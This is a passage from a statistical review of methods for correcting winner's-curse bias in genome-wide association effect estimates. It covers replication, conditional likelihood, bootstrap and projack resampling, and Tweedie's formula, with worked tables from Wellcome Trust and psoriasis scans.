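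rs17234657 also lost two-thirds of its effect, although it had the strongest result of the eleven Crohn's markers, with a z-score of about 7.4. That is so far above the assumed threshold that a correction for the threshold alone leaves the pooled estimate at 1.39. The combined estimate falls to 1.16 because the runner-up, at about 7.0, was close behind and the replication was so much weaker. (The published confidence intervals imply a pooled average nearer 1.32, which is still well above 1.16.) The two stages differ by more than three standard errors, which is a lot even for a top-ranked marker. The patients in the two stages may have differed in some way, and the estimator cannot distinguish that from ranking bias.

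Selection makes an effect estimate more likely to fall in replication but does not guarantee that it will. The variant rs10801047 had a larger effect in the replication than in the scan, and its combined odds ratio of 1.44 takes the larger replication effect into account. A threshold correction applied to the scan alone had reduced the variant's odds ratio to 1.09.

rs9292777 has a combined estimate above both of its stages. Its scan result was close to the marker above it and well clear of the one below, so its rank suggests that chance lowered its score more than raised it. In simulations modelled on these data, the pooled average for the second-ranked Crohn's marker was too low. Two markers were much stronger than the rest and about equally strong, so the second place went to whichever had worse luck.

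Bowden and Dudbridge did not know exactly how the original researchers chose markers, so they used the p-value of the least significant marker in each list as the threshold. This assumption affects only the lowest-ranked marker, since each of the others has another marker from the list ranked below it. When they raised the assumed threshold a thousandfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.05, the estimate for rs12061474 changed only from 1.00 to 1.06.

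### Objections to relying on replication

A replication is often small, so its estimate is imprecise. For one Crohn's marker, the replication's 95% interval ran from 1.02 to 1.37, a range that includes both almost no effect and the scan's estimate of 1.27. The combined estimate was meant to be more precise, but in both diseases it hardly differed from the replication estimate, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Bowden and Dudbridge attribute this to the replications being large relative to the scans. When they simulated a scan of 20,000 cases and 20,000 controls with a replication a tenth of that size, the combined estimate gained more precision, particularly for the top-ranked markers. Combining the data could reduce the variance by at most elevenfold, for a marker that selection barely affected.

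Pooling without adjustment is simpler, but it brings back part of the bias. The fraction of the scan's inflation that remains in the pooled average equals the scan's share of the subjects, which is half if the stages are equal in size and 91% if the scan is ten times larger. MRC IEU compared the methods on a simulated trait with a million markers and 50,000 people in each stage. In the simulation, 33 markers passed the genome-wide threshold. The table gives the average bias for markers with positive estimates and the root mean squared error for all 33.

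| Estimate | Average bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Scan alone | +0.0127 | 0.0153 |
| Replication alone | −0.0005 | 0.0071 |
| Pooled average | +0.0061 | 0.0087 |
| Bowden–Dudbridge | −0.0007 | 0.0071 |
| Weighted by disagreement | +0.0011 | 0.0073 |

The pooled average has a larger error than the replication alone, even though it uses twice as many people, because the scan's bias outweighs the gain in precision. The last method treats the difference between the two stages' estimates as an estimate of the scan's bias. It adds the square of that difference to the scan's variance, so the scan gets less weight when the two estimates are further apart. One simulated data set with 33 markers is not enough to show whether the last method is more or less accurate than replication alone or Bowden and Dudbridge's estimate.

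Some statisticians question whether unbiasedness is the right aim. *Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) compares estimators for a trial of two treatments by their mean squared error. By that standard the unbiased two-stage estimator is inadmissible, meaning that another estimator does at least as well for all true effects and better for some. The plain pooled average is admissible and has the smallest possible worst-case error. But a genome scan tests far more than two markers, and most have no effect. When Bowden and Dudbridge added 300,000 markers with no effect to their simulations, the pooled average had a larger error than either their estimate or the replication estimate alone.

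Even there, an estimator that corrected the pooled average for the threshold but not for rank usually had the smallest error, though it was still biased. Bowden and Dudbridge still prefer an unbiased estimate. They argue that large samples make the error small in absolute terms, so readers tend to accept estimates as they are. They add that an upward bias would lead researchers to pursue false associations, since real effects are small too. These arguments matter less to someone who wants the most accurate value for one marker.

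Rare variants are harder to measure again. For a trait such as height, a variant with a frequency of 0.5% needs about 42 times as many subjects as one with a frequency of 30% to reach the same standard error. A variant found in only one population may have no second sample. A replication in another population can also mislead, because LD differs between populations. Suppose a marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the causal variant in the first population and 0.6 in the second. Its standardized effect would fall by a third even if the scan had no winner's curse. Researchers without a suitable second sample can hold back part of their original sample, which reduces power as described above, or correct the scan's estimate without new data.

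Collecting new subjects is also expensive, and a consortium that has already pooled every available cohort may have none left. Bowden and Dudbridge answer that geneticists require replication before they accept an association, so the second sample usually exists. Most uses of an effect size, such as predicting a person's risk, involve associations that have already replicated.

But researchers need an estimate to decide how large the replication should be, and at that point they have only the scan. If they use the naive estimate, the replication will be too small. For example, markers with μ = 4 that pass the threshold have an average score of 5.9. A replication designed for 80% power based on that score actually has 48% power, so about half of such replications would fail even though the effect is real. Bowden and Dudbridge accept that a correction based on the scan alone is sometimes necessary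 for this purpose, and they consider a rough one good enough.

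## Second view: correct for having passed the threshold

Readers of a published scan know each listed marker's z-score and that it passed a cut-off. People who hold the second view use both facts to estimate the true effect that best explains the observed score, given that only scores beyond the cut-off could have been reported. If this works, researchers can correct an estimate without recruiting more participants or holding back data.

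### Dividing the likelihood by the power

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value were true, and the usual estimate is the value that makes it largest. Zöllner and Pritchard (2007), in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, replaced it with the probability of the data given that the result was significant:

conditional likelihood = probability of the data / power

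The numerator, the ordinary likelihood of the data, needs no adjustment because the observed data were significant. The denominator, the probability of passing the significance threshold, is smaller for weak effects than for strong ones, so dividing by it shifts the estimate towards weaker effects.

Zöllner and Pritchard applied this to the counts of each genotype among people with and without a disease. They estimated the population frequencies of the genotypes and the penetrances, meaning the probability that someone with a given genotype has the disease. Researchers recruit far more patients than a random sample would contain, so the counts alone don't determine the penetrances. Zöllner and Pritchard took the prevalence of the disease from outside data and required the penetrances to average to it. To find the maximum, they drew 30,000 random sets of parameters, kept the best one, and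 improved it through 3,000 rounds of small changes.

In their simulations of additive effects, the uncorrected estimate was 20% too high on average across all settings. The correction removed most of the bias but left a slight downward bias and made the estimates more variable. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* traces the downward bias to data sets with a test statistic close to the threshold. For these, the most likely explanation was usually a weak effect, even when the simulated effect was moderate.

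Several others worked on the same idea within two years. According to Forde and colleagues, Garner derived the distribution of a GWAS estimate that has passed the threshold in 2007, a bell curve with everything below the threshold removed. In 2009 Xiao and Boehnke simplified Zöllner and Pritchard's method to two unknowns, the variant's frequency in controls and the difference in frequency between cases and controls. Their correction reduced the bias and MSE of the log odds ratio, except for large effects in high-powered studies.

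### A version that needs only the z-score

Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating Odds Ratios in Genome Scans*, reduced the problem to one unknown. They needed only the estimate and its standard error, which most papers report, so their method also works on scans whose genotypes are not public. With μ and c as before, and z for the observed score, the conditional likelihood is

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

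The denominator is the power, with one term for passing in the positive direction and one for passing in the negative direction.

To find the maximum, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to μ and set the result to zero. This gives

z = μ + [φ(c − μ) − φ(c + μ)] / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

The right side is the average z-score of a marker with true effect μ when it passes the threshold. Apart from the terms for the negative direction, it is the formula for the inflated average from the start of the report. The maximum is therefore the value of μ whose average reported score equals the observed score. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) also notes this. Geneticists use the same matching in the method of moments for crosses.

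Ghosh and colleagues proposed three estimates:

- the maximum of L(μ)
- the mean of L(μ), after rescaling the curve so that the area under it is 1
- the average of the maximum and the mean, often called the compromise estimator.

So and colleagues point out that the mean is the Bayesian posterior mean of μ under a prior that treats every value of μ as equally plausible. Ghosh and colleagues found that the maximum had a smaller MSE when the true effect was close to zero, while the mean had a smaller MSE when the effect was further from zero, so they combined the two.

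In *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios in genome-wide association studies*, Zhong and Prentice (2008) used the truncated distribution of the log odds ratio. One of their estimates is the μ for which the observed score would be the median of all scores that pass the threshold. Another is a weighted average of the corrected and uncorrected estimates. They also covered studies that genotyped all the markers in some subjects and only the promising ones in the rest. They found that the bias selection causes in the standard error was negligible compared with the bias in the effect.

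### Three hits

The table gives the corrected values for three z-scores at the genome-wide threshold, c = 5.45.

| Observed z | Maximum | Mean | Average of the two | Median method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.13 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A score of 7.13 is far enough above the threshold that a marker with μ = 7 would nearly always have passed, so there is little to correct. Corrections were also small in the output of MRC IEU's software, where the maximum lowered the estimates by 1% to 7% for the six strongest markers in its simulated scan, which had z-scores between 6.5 and 7.3.

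The correction reduces a score of 5.9 by about a third. It is right on average for a marker with μ = 4, since such markers average 5.9 when they pass, but the uncertainty is very large. A 95% confidence interval from the truncated distribution runs from about 0 to 7.7. The ordinary interval, from 3.9 to 7.9, has almost the same upper end but excludes all the weak effects that could also have produced this score.

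The third score, 5.6, is only 0.3 lower than the second, but the maximum falls from 4.0 to 0.5. A marker with no effect averages 5.62 when it passes in the positive direction, so 5.6 is lower than the average false positive in that direction. A solution above zero exists only because a very weak marker occasionally passes in the negative direction. At μ = 0.5, about one pass in 280 is negative, which lowers the average score from 5.64 to 5.60.

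Between these two scores, small differences in z make large differences in the estimate. A score of 5.7 gives an estimate of 1.9, and a score of 5.8 gives 3.2. The noise in a z-score has a standard deviation of 1, so whether a marker scored 5.6 or 5.9 is mostly chance. The correction turns that difference of 0.3 standard errors into a difference of 3.5 in the estimate.

The maximum is unstable here because the likelihood has no sharp peak. At z = 5.6, the likelihood at μ = 4 is still 63% of its value at μ = 0.5, so the score is weak evidence for distinguishing a marker with almost no effect from one with a substantial effect. The mean of the likelihood averages over the whole plateau, so it changes more gradually, from 2.6 at z = 5.6 to 3.6 at z = 5.9.

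### When the correction makes matters worse

The instability would matter less if strong markers never scored close to the threshold. When a marker with μ = 5.45 passes, though, about a fifth of its scores fall between 5.45 and 5.7, and the maximum then puts its effect below 2. Averaging over every score that passes, weighted by its probability, gives approximate values for the MSE in squared standard errors:

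| True μ | Uncorrected | Maximum | Mean | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 5.45 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

All three corrections greatly reduce the error at μ = 2. At μ = 4, the maximum has a larger error than no correction, although its bias is smaller. Its estimates average about 3.0, so it replaces an upward bias of 1.9 with a downward bias of 1.0. The rest of its error is scatter. From μ = 5.45 upwards, the uncorrected estimate has a smaller error than all three.

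These figures fit what the statisticians reported about their own methods. Ghosh and colleagues claimed large improvements in bias and MSE for small to moderate effects, but conceded that the maximum "has no special optimality properties" in this setting. The good properties of maximum likelihood usually depend on large samples, and here each marker supplies only one draw from a truncated distribution. Zhong and Prentice found their weighted estimate nearly unbiased except at very low power, but at low to moderate power all their corrected estimates varied more than the uncorrected one.

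In MRC IEU's simulated scan, taking the maximum of the conditional likelihood reduced bias but made the estimates less accurate overall. Among the markers with positive estimates, the average bias went from +0.0127 to −0.0039, but over all 33 significant markers, the root mean squared error rose from 0.0153 to 0.0166. Taking the mean of the likelihood instead lowered the error to 0.0097, and averaging the two estimates lowered it to 0.0129. The average did worse than the mean alone because few of the significant markers had true effects near zero, where the maximum is more accurate. Forde and colleagues, who also compared the methods on UK Biobank data, conclude that conditional likelihood tends to perform poorly.

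### The correction on the Wellcome Trust scans

Bowden and Dudbridge applied the compromise estimator to the Wellcome Trust markers for type 1 diabetes and Crohn's disease, using only the scans. Their published odds ratios can be compared with the replications:

| Marker | Disease | Scan | Corrected | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs17696736 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| rs7722135 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.27 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
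| rs2666236 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.21 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| rs12061474 | Type 1 diabetes | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| rs4958847 | Crohn's disease | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| rs10801047 | Crohn's disease | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.47 |

The correction reduced the average gap between the scan and the replication for the ten diabetes markers from 0.14 to 0.05 on the log odds scale. For the eleven Crohn's disease markers, the gap was 0.09 both before and after correction. The replications also contain error, particularly the Crohn's replication, which was smaller, so neither comparison measures accuracy precisely.

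The Crohn's marker rs10801047 accounts for much of the difference between the diseases. It was the least significant of the Crohn's markers, as rs12061474 was of the diabetes markers, so both sat exactly at the cut-off that Bowden and Dudbridge assumed. Both therefore received the largest possible correction, which removed 73% of the log odds ratio. This was appropriate for the diabetes marker but not for the Crohn's marker. The formula uses only the z-score and the cut-off, so it could not correct them differently.

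### Which threshold?

The method also needs the right cut-off, because different cut-offs can give very different corrections. In the Wellcome Trust scan, the diabetes marker rs2542151 had an odds ratio of 1.33. Bowden and Dudbridge assumed a threshold of p = 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ and obtained a corrected odds ratio of 1.27. Ghosh and colleagues had assumed 5 × 10⁻⁷ and obtained 1.09. The replication gave 1.29. On the log odds scale, the first correction removed about a sixth of the effect and the second removed about 70%.

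The marker's z-score, calculated from its confidence interval, was about 5.3. That is 1.1 above the looser cut-off (4.24) but only 0.3 above the stricter one (5.03), which puts it in the unstable region. The z-score of 5.6 in the worked example is also sensitive to the threshold. Its maximum is 0.5 with a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, 1.1 with Dudbridge and Gusnanto's slightly looser threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, and 4.2 with a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

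In principle, the correct threshold is the one that determined whether anyone would see the estimate. This depends on what the researchers would have done with a weaker result, which papers seldom record. They may have taken every marker below some p-value into a replication and added a few weaker ones near plausible genes. They may also have highlighted only the markers that passed a stricter threshold. A reader who applies the genome-wide threshold to a marker that would have been reported even at p = 10⁻⁵ will correct its effect size too much. A reader who learns of the marker from a press report faces a stricter selection than the one in the paper, because the press might not have covered a weaker result.

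In 2002, Siegmund suggested loosening the threshold for linkage scans, which reduces the inflation but lets in many false positives. He proposed widening the confidence intervals to allow for the number of tests. The estimates then depend less on a formula near the cut-off, but the intervals are less informative.

### What the threshold leaves out

Conditional likelihood corrects each marker's effect size as if the scan had tested no others. The number of markers affects the result only through the threshold, as *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* acknowledges. Two scans with the same threshold would give the same correction for a z-score of 7, whether that score was far above the rest or only slightly above twenty others.

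The method therefore corrects threshold bias but not ranking bias. *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* makes this point about the compromise estimator in particular, and Forde and colleagues argue that only a method that considers all the effects jointly can properly correct ranking bias. The remaining bias is most visible in the top-ranked markers, whose scores are so far above the cut-off that the correction changes their estimates almost not at all. The strongest diabetes marker, rs17696736, kept its odds ratio of 1.37 after correction, but its odds ratio in the replication was 1.16. The strongest Crohn's marker also kept its full odds ratio.

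## Third view: repeat the selection on resampled data

Proponents of the third view attribute the winner's curse to the whole procedure behind a result, including the ranking of variants, which conditional likelihood leaves out. They therefore repeat that procedure on resampled data and measure how much the selected variants' estimated effects shrink in subjects whose data were not used to select them.

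Sun (2008), in *"Model" Selection Bias in Genome-Wide Genetic Mapping Studies*, compares this to testing a prediction formula. A formula looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data, so statisticians fit it on part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with different parts. In a genome scan, finding the gene corresponds to fitting the formula, and estimating the gene's effect corresponds to testing the formula.

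### Drawing a new sample from the old one

The usual tool is the bootstrap. A researcher with data on n people picks one at random, copies that person's data, puts the person back, and repeats until the new sample has n entries. Some people appear several times and others not at all. The chance of missing a given person in all n draws is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

so each new sample leaves out about 37% of the people. With 1,000 people, about 632 of them fill the 1,000 places.

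Estimates from bootstrap samples vary around the original estimate about as much as estimates from repeated studies would vary around the true effect. The original data therefore stand in for the population, and the people left out of a bootstrap sample can act as a small replication sample.

### Three estimates from one set of draws

Sun and Bull (2005), in *Reduction of selection bias in genomewide studies by resampling*, applied this idea to linkage scans, where researchers draw whole families. Each round of their bootstrap has three steps:

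1. Draw families with replacement and scan the drawn families.
2. Find the location with the strongest result, and discard the round if it misses the genome-wide threshold.
3. Estimate the effect at that location in the drawn families (β_D) and again in the families left out (β_E).

The winning location can differ from round to round. The average gap between β_D and β_E estimates how much the procedure inflates its winners. Sun and Bull used it to correct β_N, the naive estimate from the full data, and they also proposed two alternatives:

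- shrinkage estimate = β_N − average of (β_D − β_E)
- out-of-sample estimate = average of β_E
- weighted estimate = 0.368 β_N + 0.632 × average of β_E

The weight of 0.632 is the share of families that a typical draw includes.

*Resampling methods to reduce the selection bias in genetic effect estimation* tested all three on simulated disease data. The effect in that study is the excess sharing of DNA among affected relatives.

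| Location | True effect | Naive | Weighted | Out-of-sample | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Chromosome 9 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Chromosome 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Chromosome 6 (false positive) | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The shrinkage estimate was the best of the three for the false positive and the worst for the real genes. The researchers recommend it when power is low (below about 20% in their examples) and the weighted estimate otherwise. That advice is hard to follow because power depends on the true effect, which is unknown.

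The shrinkage estimate removes so much partly because, when a draw includes extra copies of the families in which a marker looks strong, fewer of those families are left out. In a large sample, β_E falls below the full-sample estimate by about as much as β_D rises above it, on average, so the gap between them is about twice the inflation that the redrawing caused.

For a single marker and the genome-wide threshold, this gives a corrected z-score of 4.2 for an observed score of 5.6, and 4.8 for an observed score of 5.9. Maximizing the conditional likelihood gave 0.5 and 4.0 for these scores, so the bootstrap estimate is much less sensitive to small differences near the cut-off. But a marker with no effect that scores 5.6 by chance also keeps a corrected score of 4.2, because both the bootstrap samples and the subjects left out of them come from the data in which chance made that marker look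 strong. According to Forde and colleagues, Sun and Bull noticed this upward bias for small effects and called it residual bias.

Sun's simulation of a single marker shows the same pattern. The bootstrap reduced the average inflation from 49% to 20% at 10% power, and from 17% to almost nothing at 50% power.

Sun also reports a linkage scan of blood pressure in about 330 families. Two locations passed the threshold. The naive estimates of the share of blood pressure variation they explained were 55% and 46%, which add up to more than 100%. The bootstrap estimates were 13% and 11%.

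### Correcting a whole list of markers

Sun and Bull corrected only the strongest location. In 2011, Faye and colleagues extended the method to every marker that a GWAS reports, and their group released it as a program called BR-squared. The program repeats the researchers' selection rule in each bootstrap sample, whether that rule is a cut-off, the top 20 markers, or both. For example, it corrects the third-ranked marker by averaging the gaps of whichever markers ranked third in the bootstrap samples.

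The marker in third place changes from sample to sample, and a marker with a rare variant has a larger standard error and so a larger gap. BR-squared therefore rescales the gaps to allow for how common each variant is. Faye and colleagues also removed the negative correlation between the drawn and left-out estimates, which would otherwise have made the correction too strong.

The importance of ranking is clearest in a scan of long-term blood sugar in 667 people with type 1 diabetes. One marker out of 841,342 passed the genome-wide threshold, with these estimated effects on the logarithm of blood sugar:

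| Estimate | Effect |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.045 |
| Bootstrap of this marker alone | 0.037 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.032 |
| Bootstrap of the whole scan | 0.003 |
| Second group of 637 people | 0.005 |

The second and third estimates correct only for the threshold. The fourth also corrects for the marker having ranked first out of 841,342, and it is far closer to the result in the second group. But this is only one marker, and the second group's estimate had a standard error of about 0.01, so the true effect could be several times larger than 0.005.

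Resampling people requires their genotypes and a lot of computing. BR-squared took 45 minutes of processor time to correct a psoriasis scan of about 440,000 markers with 1,000 bootstrap samples. Computing confidence intervals took 22 days, because the program has to repeat the whole correction on 100 further resampled data sets.

BR-squared also sets an estimate to zero if the correction would change its sign. This rule keeps the correction from reversing the sign of a real effect, but the estimates for a top-ranked marker with no effect then can't average zero, because some are positive and none are negative. Zhou and Wright (2015) tested this in *The projack* with real genotypes from 89 people, whom they labelled as cases and controls at random so that no marker had any effect. BR-squared's average estimate was still about 1.5 standard errors for the highest-ranked marker and −2.0 for the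 lowest.

### The projack

Zhou and Wright proposed the projack, which divides the subjects into K equal groups instead of drawing them with replacement. Researchers rank the markers using all but one of the groups, then record the effects in the group they held back. They hold back each group in turn, repeat the process for many random divisions, and average the effects recorded at each rank. In Zhou and Wright's idealized model, the estimates are exactly unbiased if all the markers have the same true effect.

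With a large K, the ranking uses nearly the whole sample, as the original scan did, but the estimates become highly variable. Lowering K makes the estimates steadier, but they then describe the markers that a smaller study would have ranked highly. Zhou and Wright suggest a K between 5 and 10.

They also give a version for researchers who have only the z-scores. It adds a random number γ to each score, with mean 0 and variance 1/(K − 1), and calculates

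z′ = z + γ

c = Kz − (K − 1)z′ = z − (K − 1)γ

The score z′ stands in for the result from the larger portion of the sample, and c for the result from the held-out group. Researchers rank the markers by z′, record c at each rank, and average over at least 1,000 repetitions.

With K = 5, suppose a marker scores 6.2 and draws γ = 0.4. Its z′ rises to 6.6, which may move it up the list, but its c falls to 4.6. If it draws γ = −0.4 instead, its z′ is 5.8 and its c is 7.8. Subtracting four times the noise makes the errors in z′ and c independent, as they would be in two separate groups of people. A marker whose rank depends on γ therefore gets a lower average. A marker so far ahead that it always comes first keeps the same score, because the noise averages out.

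Zhou and Wright illustrated the method with the psoriasis scan, which compared about 1,350 cases with 1,400 controls. For replication, researchers had measured the markers again in about 5,000 cases and 5,000 controls. The last column below shows the replication's log odds ratio as a share of the scan's.

| Marker | z in scan | Odds ratio in scan | Odds ratio in replication | Share of effect kept |
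|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs12191877 | 15.34 | 2.79 | 2.64 | 95% |
| rs2082412 | 6.20 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 82% |
| rs17728338 | 5.20 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 86% |
| rs2201841 | 5.13 | 1.35 | 1.13 | 41% |
| rs20541 | 4.53 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 76% |
| rs610604 | 4.34 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 70% |
| rs2066807 | 4.33 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 56% |
| rs1076160 | 4.24 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 37% |
| rs12983316 | 4.23 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 27% |
| rs397211 | 3.29 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 40% |

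All ten odds ratios moved towards 1. With K = 5, the projack left the first marker's odds ratio at 2.79, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't close the gap between 15.34 and 6.20. For the markers with moderate effects, both the projack and BR-squared reduced the odds ratios below the replication estimates. The projack's average squared error was lowest at K = 6 and stayed below BR-squared's for every K from 5 to 10.

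Zhou and Wright had z-scores for only these ten markers, so they filled in the rest of the scan with about 480,000 artificial scores, distributed like the scores of markers with no effect. If many of the real markers had small effects, this would make the correction too strong, which may explain part of the excess. The replication odds ratios are also an imperfect standard. They are probably somewhat too high, because the original researchers followed up 21 markers and these ten are the ones they considered replicated.

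As with the Wellcome Trust markers, z-scores alone could not have closely predicted the replication results, because rs17728338 and rs2201841 had almost the same score, but one kept 86% of its effect in replication and the other kept 41%.

### A bootstrap from published results

Forde and colleagues wanted a bootstrap that works on published summaries and runs quickly. Their method needs only each marker's estimate and standard error:

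1. Order the markers by z-score, from the most positive to the most negative.
2. Draw one new estimate for each marker from a bell curve centred on its published estimate, with its published standard error.
3. Order the markers again by their new z-scores.
4. At each rank, subtract the marker's original z-score from its new one. This gap estimates the bias at that rank.
5. Fit a smooth curve to the gaps, and subtract the curve's value from the original z-score at each rank.

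The table shows the steps for five markers, A to E. Both the original scores and the draws are invented.

| Rank | Original z | Marker at this rank after the draw | New z | Gap | Smoothed gap | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 (A) | B | 6.4 | +0.9 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.5 (B) | A | 5.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 (C) | C | 4.3 | +0.3 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 (D) | E | 2.1 | +1.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
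| 5 | 1.0 (E) | D | 1.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

B overtook A because it drew more favourable noise, so the gap at rank 1 is B's 6.4 minus its original 5.5. That gap lowers the score of A, which ranked first in the original scan. The individual gaps are too erratic to use directly. The second, for example, would raise B's score from 5.5 to 6.2. Here a straight line smooths them. In a real scan, Forde and colleagues fit a flexible curve through about a million gaps, so each marker's correction uses many neighbouring gaps. One draw per marker is therefore enough, whereas Faye and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples.

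If a correction would reverse the sign of an effect, the method sets the effect to zero, and if it would make an effect larger, the method leaves the effect unchanged. Forde and colleagues say that these rules rarely apply to significant markers.

Simon and Simon (2013), in *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap*, had described the same gap at each rank ten years earlier, using repeated draws. They also pointed out that gaps estimated this way are usually too small. Observed scores include noise, so they are more spread out than true effects. Drawing new scores around the observed ones therefore simulates a scan whose markers are further apart than they really are, so their order changes less.

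### How much of the bias the bootstrap misses

We can calculate the shortfall for a simple case, although this calculation is not taken from the published papers. Suppose the true effects μ, measured in standard errors, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, and the scan tests a very large number of independent markers.

The observed score z is μ plus noise of variance 1, so its variance is A + 1. On average, noise accounts for a fraction 1/(A + 1) of each observed score, and an ideal correction would remove that fraction.

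The bootstrap adds a second layer of noise, so the new scores have variance A + 2. On average, the new noise makes up 1/(A + 2) of a new score, and this is the gap that the method measures. The new scores are also more spread out than the originals. At any given rank, the new score is √((A + 2)/(A + 1)) times the original. Multiplying the two gives the fraction of the original score that the method removes:

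1/(A + 2) × √((A + 2)/(A + 1)) = 1/√((A + 1)(A + 2))

When A = 1, the method should remove 0.5 of each score but removes only 0.41. When no marker has an effect (A = 0), it should remove the whole score but removes only 0.71 of it. The shortfall shrinks as A grows, and at A = 4 the method removes 0.18 when it should remove 0.20. By the same reasoning, the projack with K = 5 removes 0.53 when A = 1, which is slightly too much.

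Simon and Simon's simulations of 1,000 effects are consistent with these fractions. When no effect was real, the basic bootstrap reduced the MSE to 10% of its original value, close to the predicted 9%. With A = 1, it reduced the MSE to 54%, compared with a predicted 52%. Real genetic effects don't follow a single bell curve, since most markers have almost no effect and a few have large ones. A marker far above the rest barely changes rank, so the bootstrap makes almost no correction to it, but little correction is needed.

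Simon and Simon reduced the shortfall by applying the bootstrap to its own estimate of the bias. In the simulation with no real effects, this second correction lowered the MSE from 10% to 4%, but with A = 1 it lowered the MSE only from 54% to 53%. They saw no benefit from a third round. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which applies the bootstrap to the better of two treatments in a randomized experiment, uses a different remedy. If the two treatments' averages are close, one version sets them equal before drawing the new data, so that the bootstrap no longer exaggerates the distance between them.

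Forde and colleagues' method also draws each marker's noise independently, although linkage disequilibrium (LD) makes the errors of nearby markers similar. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, studied the extreme case in which every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ and all the true effects are equal. In that case, correlation multiplies the ranking bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the bias and independent draws would overcorrect. The problem should be milder in a genome scan, because markers far apart are nearly independent. Researchers who have the genotypes can avoid it by resampling people, which keeps each person's correlated markers together.

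## Fourth view: shrink every estimate using the whole scan

How far to trust a z-score of 4 depends on the other markers in the scan. If thousands of them have true effects of about that size, the score is probably about right. If almost all the other scores look like noise, the marker more likely has a weak effect that noise exaggerated. Supporters of the fourth view use every marker, significant or not, to work out how large true effects tend to be. They then shrink each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on the spread of true effects and the noise in that estimate.

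### When the true effects are normal

Take again the simple case that showed how much of the bias the bootstrap misses, in which the true effects μ are normal with mean 0 and variance A. Noise makes up a fraction 1/(A + 1) of a score on average, so the best estimate keeps the rest:

E(μ | z) = z × A / (A + 1)

The left side is the average true effect of the markers that score z. With A = 1, a score of 6 becomes 3, and a score of 1 becomes 0.5. Over the whole scan, this shrinkage reduces the mean squared error (MSE) from 1 to 0.5.

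Researchers can estimate A from the scores. The noise has variance 1, so the average squared score is A + 1. If 1,000 scores have an average square of 2, A is about 1. In Bayesian terms, the distribution of true effects is the prior, and the distribution of μ among markers with a given score is the posterior. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the same data that they correct.

A well-known result by James and Stein fits this description. They multiplied each of p scores by

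1 − (p − 2) / (sum of the squared scores)

and showed that the expected squared error, added up over all the scores, is smaller than if the scores are left alone. For 1,000 scores whose squares add up to 2,000, the multiplier is 0.501. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (2023) explains that this is the posterior mean under a normal prior, with A estimated from the scores.

### Tweedie's formula

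Genetic effects don't follow a single bell curve, so researchers need a rule that works for other shapes. Let π(μ) be the distribution of true effects, whatever it is, and let p(z) be the resulting distribution of scores across the scan. A score of z can come from any μ, so p(z) adds up all the possibilities:

p(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) π(μ) dμ

Now differentiate with respect to z. The slope of φ(z − μ) is (μ − z)φ(z − μ), which gives

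p′(z) = ∫ (μ − z) φ(z − μ) π(μ) dμ

Dividing by p(z) turns the right side into the average of μ − z among the markers that score z, which is E(μ | z) − z. The left side becomes p′(z)/p(z), the slope of log p(z). Hence

E(μ | z) = z + d/dz log p(z)

This is Tweedie's formula. Because the prior π has dropped out, the formula requires only p(z), the distribution of observed scores, and a scan supplies about a million draws from it. Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a way to correct the largest of many estimates. Efron notes elsewhere that such methods need many parallel estimates, and that suitable data sets were scarce before the 1990s.

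The table applies the formula to a score of 4 in three imaginary scans. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the count from one bin to the next, divided by 0.2, the distance between the bins.

| Markers scoring 3.8 to 4.0 | Markers scoring 4.0 to 4.2 | Slope of log p | Estimate of μ at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 120 | −2.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 180 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

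In the first scan, the counts fall as fast as they would if no marker had any effect, so the estimate is zero. A steep fall means that far more markers have true values below 4 than above it, so most markers that score 4 do so because chance raised their scores. If the counts fall slowly, chance lowers nearly as many scores to 4 as it raises.

### Priors with many zeros

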